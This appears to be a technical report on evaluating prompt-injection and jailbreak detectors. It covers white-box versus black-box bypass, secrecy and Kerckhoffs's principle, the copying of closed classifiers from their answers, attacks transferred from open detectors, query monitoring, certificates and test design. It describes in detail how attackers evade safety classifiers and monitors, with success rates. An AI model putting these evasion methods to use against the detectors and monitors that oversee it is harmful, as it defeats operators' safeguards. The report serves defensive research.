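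These results don't set an upper limit on the risk, because Biswas selected paraphrases by detector score alone, without considering whether the payload still worked. When several of the four paraphrases would have passed the detector, the lowest-scoring one may not have been the one that best preserved the instruction. An attacker with access to the protected model could try each paraphrase that passes and keep one that works, or use the original unchanged if it already passes. Biswas therefore treats the overall rates of 15% and 16% as lower limits and expects a stronger search to exceed them.

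### When white-box attacks do worse

White-box attacks sometimes achieve less than black-box ones, which may seem to contradict the ordering. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt, and succeeded 96% of the time with gradients and 98% with reinforcement learning. In the tests of BASIS, three of the four optimised attacks never succeeded, although a few working injections from the static set had passed.

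The ordering compares the best attacker at each level of access, and GCG is only one method a white-box attacker can use. An attacker who has the weights and sees GCG fail can switch to a search guided by scores, or go back to a handwritten injection that already worked.

An attacker who has the weights can also combine methods. Suppose a gradient attack gets 40 of 100 payloads past a detector, a search without gradients gets 70 past it, and 20 payloads are in both groups. The gradient attack is weaker on its own, but running both methods gets 40 + 70 − 20 = 90 payloads through, compared with 70 for the search alone.

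If a white-box attack scores lower than a black-box attack on the same payloads, with the same permitted texts and the same access to the protected model, the white-box search was too weak to measure W. The lower score isn't evidence that the detector is safer against attackers who know more. A better white-box attack would raise the lower limit on W, but it wouldn't set an upper limit, because nobody can try every strategy. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

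A more practical version of the objection is that real attackers may be unskilled. Someone who has the weights but little skill or patience may do worse than an expert with only the public interface, and the human participants in the competition did outperform the automated search. An operator estimating likely losses can reasonably give some weight to the kinds of attacks seen in practice. But that estimate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, which neither PIDS-Bench nor the MLCommons benchmark measures.

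## How far keeping a detector secret protects it

PIDS-Bench and the MLCommons benchmark both assume an attacker who can't see inside the system. An operator can try to make this assumption true by keeping a detector's weights, and perhaps its design, secret. How much this helps depends on what attackers can still learn from outside and on what the operator can do once the secret is out.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

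Security engineers tend to distrust this kind of secrecy, and they often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that its users can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

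By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding a cipher system's tables, dictionaries and devices, not its key. Many people would have to carry this material, so any battle might expose it even if every officer was loyal. He mentions a case from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his own side retake two towns.

Claude Shannon later stated Kerckhoffs' principle as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, argues more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, all easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, add that people often forget the part about replacing the key.

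Recovering from a leak is harder with a classifier than with a cipher, because a cipher's key is separate from the rest of the system, while a classifier's weights are both key and system. An operator whose weights leak has to train a new classifier, choose a new threshold and check the false positive rate again. The threshold can change a lot, as it did across Shire and Kim's five training runs. A new cipher key also makes the old one useless for reading new messages, but a new classifier trained on the same data may miss many of the same texts. A few detectors, such as DataSentinel, have a key that an operator can change in seconds, but attackers can sometimes get past them without knowing the key.

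A designer who follows the principle assumes that attackers have the detector and checks that it still works, but doesn't have to publish it. The white-box tests described earlier suggest that several detectors would fail that check, so an operator who uses a similar detector is relying on attackers not having it.

### The case for secrecy

Keeping a detector secret can still make attacks harder, because an attacker without the weights has to test draft injections on a live system, where the operator can limit queries, count the flagged ones and close accounts.

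Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument. Some authorities held that a battlefield order only had to stay secret for three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough, especially if the army could change the key. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who had broken one message could immediately read every other message in the same key.

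A text that evades a detector keeps working until the operator changes something, so the delay gained by keeping the detector secret is only useful if the operator makes changes in the meantime. Suppose an attacker needs a month of live queries to find such a text. If the operator switches every week to a detector with different weaknesses, the attacker may never finish. If the operator switches once a year, the attacker can use the text for up to eleven months.

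Secrecy also does little for a weak system. Kerckhoffs describes a staff officer who, without the key, deciphered a coded dispatch to the French war ministry within a few hours. The closed detector Azure Prompt Shield has a comparable problem. In tests by Hackett and colleagues, it missed 41% of 476 unmodified prompt injections, so an attacker doesn't need its weights to get text past it.

### How attackers learn about a closed detector

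Many closed systems contain open parts. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a chat system's safety classifier from the outside. They used four open classifiers, all of which detect harmful content rather than injections. For each one, they prepared 50 test prompts that it should block and other classifiers should allow. They sent these prompts to 22 test systems. Two had no classifier, and each of the others used one of ten.

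When the classifier screened the user's input, the method correctly determined in every system whether the candidate was present. An attacker who has identified the classifier can download it and work offline. The method needs a list of candidates, so it can't identify a classifier that a company built entirely in private. Yang and colleagues think most developers will find it more practical to fine-tune an open one, and they note that one such classifier had over a million downloads in March 2025.

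If a secret detector is a fine-tuned version of a public classifier, an attacker can use the public one to predict the detector's outputs. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how much fine-tuning changed the weights and whether the changes affect the outputs on the attacker's texts, so it has to be tested. Public training data also helps the attacker, who can train a substitute on it and expect the substitute to miss some of the same attacks as the detector.

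The weights can also leak. Kerckhoffs's argument about tables and dictionaries applies to them too, because the risk grows with the number of people and machines that hold a copy. A vendor that runs its detector only on its own servers has far fewer copies to protect than one that installs it on every customer's machines, and one of those customers may be the attacker.

Returned scores also give an attacker more information than labels do, so an operator may want to obscure them. *Caliber* (2026) tests adding random noise to the scores. In one setting, 12,042 queries to the noisy interface did not improve the two stronger copies that the attacker was training. Those tests used general classifiers, not detectors.

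### Copying a detector from its answers

An attacker can collect a closed detector's answers to many texts and train a local copy on them. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of new texts on which the copy and the original give the same answer. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) measures fidelity for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. From theory, the paper expects the error (1 − fidelity) to shrink with the square root of the number of queries L:

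error ∝ 1 / √L

At that rate, a copy that disagrees with the original on 10% of texts after 1,000 queries would disagree on 5% after 4,000 and on 1% after 100,000. The error fell faster on one of the paper's seven datasets, where doubling the queries more than halved it. These figures are only a rough guide to how many queries it would take to copy a detector, because a classifier built on DeBERTa is far more complicated than a logistic regression.

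Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, tried to copy the safety behaviour of three commercial chat systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They started from 3,600 jailbreak prompts in one experiment and 4,200 injection prompts in another. The number of queries differs from the number of starting prompts because the method keeps adding prompts and also asks the commercial system to score the copy's replies. The queries cost under $85. Their main reported result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92.

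That rate comes from multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions, so it doesn't show how often the copy and the original would block the same text. The copies were noticeably different on other measures. Yao and colleagues had three automated judges score the toxicity of replies from three systems on two sets of prompts, and the copy did worse than the original in 15 of the 18 comparisons. On jailbreaks, for example, one judge gave ChatGPT's replies an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201.

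These experiments also copied a whole chat system, so the copy learned the model's own refusals along with those of any separate classifier. To get past a detector, an attacker needs to know only about the detector. The experiments show that copying safety behaviour takes few resources, but they provide much less evidence about whether a copy is good enough to attack with.

An attacker can trust a copy of a detector too much even when it closely matches the original. Suppose the copy agrees with the original on 95% of ordinary texts, and the attacker adjusts a text until the copy labels it clean. The adjusted text may exploit a mistake that only the copy makes, so the chance that the original also labels it clean may be far below 95%. The relevant measure for the attacker is the share of adjusted texts passing the copy that also pass the original.

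A poor copy of the detector can still save an attacker many queries. The detector in the earlier example misses 2% of rewrites, so if the misses are independent, an attacker who sends rewrites without testing them first needs 50 attempts on average to get one through. If 10% of the rewrites that pass the copy also pass the original, an attacker who tests on the copy first needs only ten live attempts on average, and sets off nine alerts instead of 49.

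### Transfer from open detectors

Attackers can also use an open detector as the substitute instead of copying the secret one. Hackett and colleagues ranked the words in each text by their influence on Protect AI's open classifier, then used the rankings to attack Azure Prompt Shield. For prompt injections, this raised the mean evasion rate across eight methods from 63.8% to 70.0%, a modest gain on an already high rate.

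The attack was also only partly offline, because Hackett and colleagues took the word rankings from the open classifier but still sent the altered texts to Azure. They assumed no limit on queries. The reduction in queries may matter more than the six points, because ranking a text's words using Azure's labels alone would have taken many more submissions.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, compare an attack developed through live queries with one developed mostly on a substitute. Their target was a chat system with one classifier on its input and another on its output, both looking for harmful content. They used a set of clearly harmful requests:

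| Attack | Where the attacker developed it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording alone | Not adapted to the classifiers | 0% |
| STACK | On the target, seeing which part blocked each attempt | 71% |
| STACK, transferred | On classifiers built from a different open model | 33% |

For the input classifier alone, the live search ran from 20 starting points for 1,024 rounds each. The transferred attack needed only 40 queries to the target for each harmful request, and McKenzie and colleagues note that monitoring would be less likely to catch it.

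The 33% success rate is probably higher than a true outsider would achieve. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose which attacks to transfer by testing them on the target's individual classifiers. An outsider couldn't do that and would have to test them on the whole system, which takes more queries. Still, 33% is high for an attack developed on a different model, against a system that had completely stopped persuasive rewording.

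It is still unclear how similar two detectors must be for an attack to transfer, because the layer 24 suffix that failed to transfer was tried only on a very different kind of detector.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers avoid publishing their safety classifiers or close relatives of them. This includes offering them through public moderation interfaces, which attackers can query freely. They also suggest fine-tuning on private data or starting from a pretrained model that isn't public. To hinder attackers who probe the live system, they advise hiding which part of it blocked a request. When they wrote, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 revealed this. Response times can also reveal it, even when all refusals look alike, if requests blocked early get faster answers. They therefore suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one has blocked it.

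### Watching queries

Query monitoring means looking for signs that someone is testing the detector. An account that sends fifty versions of one paragraph, most of them flagged, is probably doing so. Yao and colleagues recommend monitoring queries and withholding or blurring the answers to suspicious ones as defences against copying, but they tested neither.

Monitoring can hinder an attacker, but an attacker can get around it by preparing on an open detector, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose finding a text that passes takes 2,000 queries, half of them flagged, and the operator closes any account after 20 flags. The attacker then needs 50 accounts, which may be a serious obstacle if opening each one requires a payment card. An attacker who prepares on an open detector might need to send only 30 texts, and if half of those are flagged, the 15 flags are too few to close even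 one account.

An operator who buys detection as a service may not see an attacker's test queries, because the attacker can open their own account with the vendor and test drafts there, as Hackett and colleagues did with Azure Prompt Shield. Only the vendor can monitor that account, and the attacker's queries may not stand out, because legitimate customers also send many attack texts when they evaluate the product.

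Indirect injections complicate monitoring further. The text arrives on a web page or in an email, and the account that submits it belongs to the victim, so closing that account would punish the wrong person. The operator can block the page or the sender, but the attacker can easily switch to another. Monitoring works better while the attacker is still practising, if they use their own account to test their own pages.

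An operator cannot see the work an attacker does offline on a copy of the detector or a substitute for it. But the final attempt has to go through the operator's system, and even if the detector labels it clean, other evidence may expose it, such as an assistant trying to email a stranger. If the operator keeps the text, an analyst can find it later and a newer detector can rescan it. This usually happens too late to stop the first successful attack, but it can stop the attacker from using the same text repeatedly. The drawback is that the stored text may contain users' private information.

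### Random and frequently replaced detectors

An operator can also make the detector less predictable. One method is to keep several detectors and choose one at random for each text. The probability that text x passes is then

P(x passes) = sum of pᵢ over the detectors that label x clean

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing detector i. With four equally likely detectors, a text that passes only one of them gets through 25% of the time. A text that passes all four always gets through, so an attacker who knows the pool will look for one of those.

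Running all four detectors and blocking whatever any of them flags would stop the first text every time. At the same thresholds, running one detector chosen at random can never catch more attacks than running all four, but it needs a quarter of the computation and causes fewer false alarms. If each detector flags a different 1% of harmless texts, running all four flags 4%, while random choice flags 1%. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that both methods flag the same share of harmless texts.

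Randomness also helps less when the attacker can try again. A text with a 25% chance of passing each time has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of passing at least once in ten submissions. Repeated queries also make noisy answers less effective against copying. In one test in *Caliber*, the attacker sent each query 64 times and took a majority vote, which raised the copy's accuracy from 44.9% to 56.0%. Using the same noise every time a given input arrives removes this advantage, and an operator could likewise always give the same text to the same detector. The attacker could then change a word in the hope of reaching a different detector, though each change might also affect whether the text passes.

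To test a detector chosen at random from a pool, researchers should give the attacker the whole pool and the probabilities, and let them optimise for the average chance of passing. The researchers should then make a new random choice for each attempt, and report the success rate for one attempt and for as many attempts as the operator would allow before closing an account. If the operator creates new detectors by repeating a training procedure, the attacker should get the procedure and data to train their own set. The researchers should then test the attacks on detectors the attacker has never seen.

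Replacing a detector regularly is similar, except that the attacker faces each version for weeks. Yao and colleagues suggest changing a system's safety policies over time but didn't test this. Defenders can judge a replacement by measuring what share of the attacks that passed the old version also pass the new one. If 80% do, the attacker loses only a fifth of their working attacks. A new version that differs only in its random seed probably shares more weaknesses with the old one than a version with new training data and a different base model.

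Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential, but thought it a deceptive advantage that armies shouldn't count on during a long campaign. An operator who plans to replace a leaked detector should at least train the replacement and choose its threshold before any leak.

### Giving outside testers access

A company can keep a detector secret from the public and still let selected outsiders examine it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of the classifiers, details of their architecture, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to classifier scores. It also provided unprotected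 versions of its models, so that testers could first develop an attack on the model and then adapt it to the classifiers.

The testers found that certain annotations, such as a false claim that a person had already reviewed the text, could get past early classifiers entirely. Anthropic says it fixed this. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers didn't recognise, so the company redesigned part of the safeguard architecture.

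UK AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI provided prototypes, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models.

Anthropic's testers had what this report calls score access and logic access. Anthropic doesn't mention giving them the classifiers' weights, so its account isn't evidence that the classifiers would withstand a gradient attack. The company says deeper access led to more sophisticated findings, which is plausible, but it gives no figures and no comparison with testers who lacked that access. It also chose what to publish. The arrangement let people outside the company check a closed detector, which answers one objection to secrecy, but customers still have to trust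 a summary.

### Where secrecy has measurable value

The value of secrecy is the difference between what the same attackers achieve with the secret and without it. No single number can cover every deployment, because the attacker's alternatives differ:

| Deployment | What the attacker can do without being seen by the operator | What secrecy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public classifier, used unchanged | Test evasion offline on the exact weights | Very little; hides at most the threshold and the way the operator splits long texts |
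| Public classifier, fine-tuned on private data | Test on a close relative | Depends on how many attacks transfer |
| Closed detector that anyone can rent | Query it through their own account | Denies gradients; the vendor can limit and watch queries |
| Closed detector used in one application, with no scores returned | Test on a copy or an unrelated substitute | The most, if the operator counts flags and closes accounts |

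There is little direct evidence for these rows. Hiding MELON's design would have lowered the attack success rate by about 19 points against an attacker who already had feedback. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that denying feedback may lower it more, since their attack with feedback succeeded 71% of the time and their attack without it 33%. But the two attacks also differed in other ways, and neither used the target's weights.

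An operator in the last row therefore has good reason to keep the detector secret, return only a plain refusal and limit repeated attempts. An operator in the first row has almost nothing left to hide, and would do better to fine-tune the classifier on private data and measure how many attacks on the public version still evade the fine-tuned one.

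## What a study of white-box bypass would need to show

The estimates of what secrecy adds are rough because the experiments behind them changed several things at once. A cleaner study would keep the detector, the payloads and the attacker's budget the same, and change only what the attacker can see. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, which have not yet been tested against gradient-based attacks, would be good detectors to start with.

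### Setting up the test

Researchers should first state the attacker's access to the detector and to the protected model separately. If they write only "white-box", readers may assume that a result for an attacker with both sets of weights shows the risk to a closed commercial model behind an open classifier. Researchers should also state what the attacker knows about the rest of the model's input. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to ignore injections. Their attacker knew the user's request and the data around the injection, which they point out favours the attacker, since a real outsider may not know all of it.

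The next step is to fix the detector's threshold at a stated false positive rate, such as 1%, before running any attack. Otherwise a detector can look robust because it flags nearly everything, as Meta's 2024 detector did in tests by Jia and colleagues. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes a small jailbreak detector with a default threshold of 0. At that threshold it flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. Raising the threshold to 2.46 cut this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of the attacks. The higher threshold also reduces how far an attacker must lower a prompt's score to avoid detection. In one of Thapliyal's tests, the attack prompts scored 3.681 on average, so an attacker would need to lower the score by about 3.7 at the default threshold but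 only about 1.2 at the higher one.

Success should mean end-to-end success, because evading the detector can weaken the payload, as it did in Biswas's tests.

Automatic scoring of the payload can count a failed injection as a success or a successful one as a failure. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that counts an injection as successful if a certain word appears in the model's reply, even inside another word, as "cat" does in "indicate". When they read 1,024 replies themselves, they found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes. They found no errors when they scored the same replies with a stricter rule, which required all nine queries to three language models to confirm the success.

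Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found the opposite error. An agent that runs out of tokens before it acts looks as if it resisted the injection. Raising the limit from 768 to 4,096 tokens per turn increased measured attack success on the same 172 undefended cases from 36.1% to 46.5%.

Researchers also adjust an attack while they develop it, for example by changing its length or starting text. They should do this on one set of payloads and report results on another, unused set, or the success rate may partly reflect tuning to particular examples. Russinovich measured this problem in a defence. A candidate version of his defence let through half as many attacks of one kind as the existing version on the development cases (6.3% against 12.6%), but four times as many on new cases (16.7% against 4.2%). The new cases also need to differ substantially from the development cases. In one of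 his test sets, 12 of the 52 examples differed from a development template only in capitalisation or a single space.

The study should report how much computation each attack used, including the number of steps, restarts, detector runs and attempts per payload. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a detector for web-browsing agents. An attacker allowed five attempts per case almost never got past either version, but an attacker allowed ten got past them in 3.1% and 5.6% of cases. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

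Each rate also needs a confidence interval based on the number of independent payloads. In one test, Russinovich ran an attack three times on the same 16 cases and treats this as a sample of 16 instead of 48.

### Measuring the value of access

The study then needs at least four attackers, with label, score, logic and white-box access to the detector. They work on the same payloads and have the same access to the protected model. The value of any kind of access is a difference:

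value of access = end-to-end success with the access − end-to-end success without it

If every attacker gets the same number of detector runs, the difference between their results measures how much the extra information helps the search. But an attacker with a local copy can usually run the detector far more times, and none of those runs raises an alert. To measure the practical advantage, the researchers should repeat the comparison, stopping the other three attackers after, say, 20 flagged queries. If they report only this second comparison, readers could attribute to gradients an advantage that comes from private testing.

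The study would benefit from a fifth attacker who has a local copy of the detector and unlimited access to its scores but can't compute gradients. This attacker should search the same set of possible texts as the white-box attacker. Gao's comparison lacked this control.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Researchers set a detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate and give each of four attackers the same 200 held-out payloads and the same number of detector runs:

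| Attacker | What the attacker can see | Payloads that succeeded | End-to-end success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | "Flagged" or "clean" | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Logic | Labels, preprocessing and threshold | 36 of 200 | 18% | 13% to 24% |
| Score | Labels and exact scores | 50 of 200 | 25% | 20% to 31% |
| White-box | All of these, plus weights and gradients | 76 of 200 | 38% | 32% to 45% |

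The differences have wider intervals, because both rates in each comparison are uncertain:

| Comparison | Value of access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White-box against label-only | 26 points | 18 to 34 |
| White-box against score | 13 points | 4 to 22 |
| Score against label-only | 13 points | 5 to 21 |
| Logic against label-only | 6 points | −1 to 13 |

In this example, the weights clearly help the attacker. Knowing the logic may help too, but the interval includes zero, so the researchers can't rule out that the six points are due to chance. With only 50 payloads per attacker and the same success rates, the interval for white-box against score access would run from −5 to 31 points, so the study couldn't show that gradients and weights help the attacker more than scores alone.

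Using the same payloads for every attacker can narrow the intervals without adding more payloads. Suppose 44 payloads succeed for both the score attacker and the white-box attacker, 32 only for the white-box attacker, and 6 only for the score attacker. The difference is still 13 points, but an interval that takes the pairing into account runs from 7 to 19.

Russinovich made a similar comparison with much smaller samples. His defence relies on a particular direction in a model's internal states. An attacker who rebuilt this direction from the published method succeeded in 0 of 12 cases, and an attacker who had the exact direction succeeded in 2 of 52. The 95% intervals, 0% to 24% and 1% to 13%, overlap so much that the results can't show whether keeping the direction secret would help. The cases and the number of optimisation steps also differed between the two attacks.

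### How a weak attack can pass for a strong defence

A gradient attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used attacks tailored to each detector to bypass ten methods for detecting images that had been slightly altered to fool a classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes a common reason for false confidence, which is that some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. Of nine defences from one conference, seven relied on this effect, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

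The same thing still happens with simple image detectors. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four of them on three datasets, using the detectors' own scores, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean images. In every case, at least 97% of the images that misled the classifier also passed the detector.

Gradient attacks on text detectors can also fail for other reasons. A step that deletes characters or looks up words in a list has no useful gradient. A score s close to 1 has almost no gradient, because its slope with respect to the logit z is s(1 − s), which is about 0.000006 at z = 12. Suppose an attack minimises the score plus 0.01 times the payload loss. If z and the payload loss have gradients of similar size, the payload term will influence the search roughly 1,600 times as much as the detector term. The search will then do little to lower the detector's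 score, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the detector is robust. They can avoid this by using z in place of the score.

Researchers who get a low success rate should therefore make several checks before they credit the detector:

- Remove the detector and run the whole attack again, optimising only for the payload. If the attack rarely works even then, it can't show much about the detector.
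- Allow more steps and more restarts from different starting texts. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured rate is too low.
- Try the unmodified payloads, and a search without gradients, on the same cases. If either does better than the gradient attack, the gradient attack has made poor use of the weights.
- Compare the token replacements that the gradient recommends with random replacements. If both lower the score equally, the gradient isn't providing useful information.

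### CounterSteer: a null result that fails the checks

CounterSteer's tests show why these checks matter, even though it has no detector. Russinovich recorded a model's internal states when it followed injected instructions and when it resisted them, and took the average difference between the two as a direction. CounterSteer subtracts a fixed amount of this direction from the model's internal state at every token while the model reads material returned by a tool, such as an email or web page.

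Russinovich gave a white-box attacker the weights of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, along with the exact direction and amount. The attacker used GCG to optimise suffixes through the defended model, with up to 500 steps and one starting point per case. Some payloads tried to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice. Others left the legitimate call in place but tried to change a value in it, such as a recipient's address. Russinovich tried two versions of the attack on the second type:

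| Payload and attack | Worked against CounterSteer, with suffix | Worked on the undefended model, without suffix | Worked on the undefended model, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the attacker's tool | 2 of 52 | 26 of 52 | 22 of 52 |
| Change a value, first version | 0 of 52 | 38 of 52 | 28 of 52 |
| Change a value, second version | 0 of 52 | 34 of 52 | 29 of 52 |

(The zeros count only successes that the gradient attack could have caused. Each version also produced one apparent success. One was identical to the result without a suffix, and the other was a scoring error in which the model had quoted the attack without obeying it.)

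In every row, the suffix did no better than the plain injection on the undefended model. That gives little reason to think the attack was strong, so its failure against the defended model isn't good evidence that the defence is strong. Russinovich makes the same point about the undefended results and declines to call the zeros white-box robustness.

However, testing a suffix without the defence is an imperfect check if the suffix was optimised against the defended model. One of the two successful tool attacks worked only with CounterSteer on, because the search had fitted its suffix to the altered model. A fresh search on the undefended model would measure the attack's strength more fairly.

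Russinovich also found a fault in the first attack on values. The attack pushed the model to make the tool call immediately, but in all 306 successful attacks of this type that he had observed, the model reasoned first. The second version let the model do so, but in 51 of the 52 cases the search stopped making progress, usually far from the target response.

A search without gradients did much better. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the attack on each of 18 cases, and at least one wording changed the value in 13 cases. Some of the most effective wordings were bland corrections with no claim of authority. For payloads that called the attacker's tool, the same search succeeded in only 3 of 18 cases, so CounterSteer seems to make that type of attack harder.

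The number of successes also depends on how a study defines success. Russinovich counted an attack on a value as successful if the agent changed the targeted value. If he had required the attacker's exact text to appear, the 13 successes would have fallen to 1. Researchers should choose between such definitions before they see the results, and report results under both if an operator might care about either.

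### The state-space detector: a budget that was too small

Thapliyal's jailbreak detector is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size set of numbers after each token it processes. It has about 54,000 parameters and takes its token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small open language model.

In one white-box test, Thapliyal used gradients to adjust the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts for 100 steps. The average score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still flagged every prompt. Thapliyal limited the total change to the embeddings so tightly that the score could hardly move. At the observed rate, the embeddings would have had to change about 600 times as much for the score to reach the threshold of 0. An attack on embeddings can make small adjustments that no real token could, but replacing a whole token can change an embedding much more than this limit allowed.

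Thapliyal then used real text to attack the same detector, which had completely withstood the embedding attack, replacing one token at a time for up to ten steps. On 30 plainly worded harmful prompts, a search that used only scores got past the detector 28 times, and a search that used gradients got past it all 30 times.

These tests can't show how much gradients help, because the results differ by only two prompts and the two searches weren't equivalent. The score-guided search covered 15 similar tokens at one position, while the gradient search covered the whole vocabulary at every position. The tests also measured evasion without checking whether a language model would still act on the altered prompts.

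Neither token attack succeeded on prompts wrapped in a standard jailbreak template, such as a role-playing scenario. Thapliyal suggests that these prompts spread the harmful signal over many tokens. If so, ten replacements may be too few, and a test that allowed more would show whether the templates are harder to disguise.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Three conclusions that are easy to confuse need very different evidence:

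| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An attacker bypassed this detector | A text that passes the detector, as configured for use, and makes the protected model carry out the payload |
| Greater access caused the higher success rate | A comparison in which only the access changes, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero |
| No attack in a stated class can succeed | A mathematical proof |

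A single working text shows that a bypass exists, but estimating how often bypasses succeed requires testing many payloads. The comparison of MELON's informed and uninformed attackers comes closest to showing an effect of access, but it tested knowledge of the defence's logic, not access to its weights. Only a proof, or certificate, can give an upper limit on the risk.

### Certificates and the attacks they cover

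*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which can add a certificate to any detector. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, an operator runs the detector on the full text, then on the text without its last token, its last two, and so on up to 20. The operator blocks the text if the detector flags any of these 21 versions.

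To prove this, suppose the detector flags a text and an attacker adds k tokens to the end, where k is at most 20. One of the 21 versions has exactly those k tokens removed, so it is identical to the original text and the detector flags it. This holds however the attacker chose the suffix, even if they had the weights. So if a detector catches 90% of a set of injections without suffixes, erase-and-check catches at least 90% of that set when suffixes of up to 20 tokens are added.

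The cost is more computation and more false alarms. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless text is

1 − 0.99^21 = 19%

The errors aren't independent in practice, because the 21 versions are nearly identical. The true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors coincide, to 21%, if none do. The operator should measure it for the whole procedure and set the threshold based on the result, which may mean catching fewer injections.

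Covering more types of attack quickly becomes impractical. If an attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a text that is 500 tokens long after the insertion needs 9,811 checks. If the attacker can scatter three tokens through the text, it needs more than 20 million.

The method fails altogether when an attacker freely rewrites an instruction, because there are no added tokens whose removal would restore a text that the detector flags. The guarantee also applies only to injections that the detector catches before tokens are added, and an attacker can choose one that it misses.

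Thapliyal offers a newer certificate, which covers small changes to embeddings. Suppose an attacker can shift every number in every token's embedding by at most δ. For a simple linear state-space classifier, each shift changes the internal state by at most δ × b, where b depends on the classifier's weights. At each later step, the classifier multiplies the existing error by at most a. The total error is therefore at most

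δb × (1 + a + a² + …) = δb / (1 − a)

provided that a is less than 1. With invented values of δ = 0.001, b = 2 and a = 0.9, the limit is 0.02. If the final score equals one number in the state and is 0.05 from the threshold, no permitted change can alter the label. If a is 1 or more, the limit keeps growing with the length of the text.

Thapliyal tested this on a small classifier of toxic comments. Training it to keep a below 1 raised the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate from 41.0% to 59.2% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 25.7% at δ = 0.001. But 0.0001 is well below the average difference between the embeddings of a word and its misspelling, so a certificate at that δ doesn't cover a typical typo. An attacker who paraphrases a sentence changes the embeddings far more, and may also change the number of tokens.

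The proof covers only the small comment classifier, not the jailbreak detector that Thapliyal bypassed with token replacements, even though the paper presents certifiability as that detector's main advantage over a simpler linear one. That advantage is doubtful, because a linear classifier that averages token embeddings is easy to certify in the same way. Shifting every number in the embeddings by at most δ changes its score by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

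A certificate against free rewriting would have to cover every text that makes the protected model carry out the payload. Nobody knows how to describe that set precisely, and it changes with the model, the system prompt and the user's request.

### Retraining and retesting

Without a certificate, a white-box test applies only to the version of the detector that the researchers attacked. A developer who retrains the detector should check the false positive rate, replay the old attacks, and then run a new attack against the new weights.

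Replaying old attacks isn't enough, because the new version of a defence may miss different texts. It can also make a defence look better than it is. Russinovich replayed 2,018 texts that had beaten other defences in a public competition, some more than once, for a total of 2,052 trials. None worked against CounterSteer, whereas new wordings changed a value in 13 of 18 cases. The old texts worked in only 128 trials even without a defence, because their writers had aimed them at other models.

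A developer can also make adaptive attacks part of the training. Cao and colleagues did this with WARD, which reads a web page's text and screenshot along with the user's request. They first trained it on about 177,000 examples, then on pages containing instructions aimed at the detector itself. After that they repeated a cycle three times:

1. A language model writes an injection, using the detector's earlier verdicts and reasoning to improve it, with up to five attempts per case.
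2. A second check discards any text that is no longer a realistic attack with the intended goal.
3. The researchers train the detector on the texts that got past it.

In tests on new websites, this reduced how often the attacker got past the smaller version of WARD from 28.8% to 5.6% of cases. Both percentages would fit a sample of 160 cases, and with a sample that small the second rate would plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The same language model wrote the attacks in training and testing, so Cao and colleagues also tested WARD with a separate attack framework that used a different model. Those attacks succeeded in about 3% of 1,700 cases against WARD, compared with 92% against Meta's Prompt Guard.

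WARD's results are among the best for any injection detector against an adaptive attacker, but its false positive rate of below 0.4% was measured on harmless web pages. The second set of tests used other kinds of document, on which WARD might raise more false alarms. Both attackers rewrote text in response to feedback. Cao and colleagues released the model, so an attacker could also compute gradients from it, and these tests didn't measure how well that would work.

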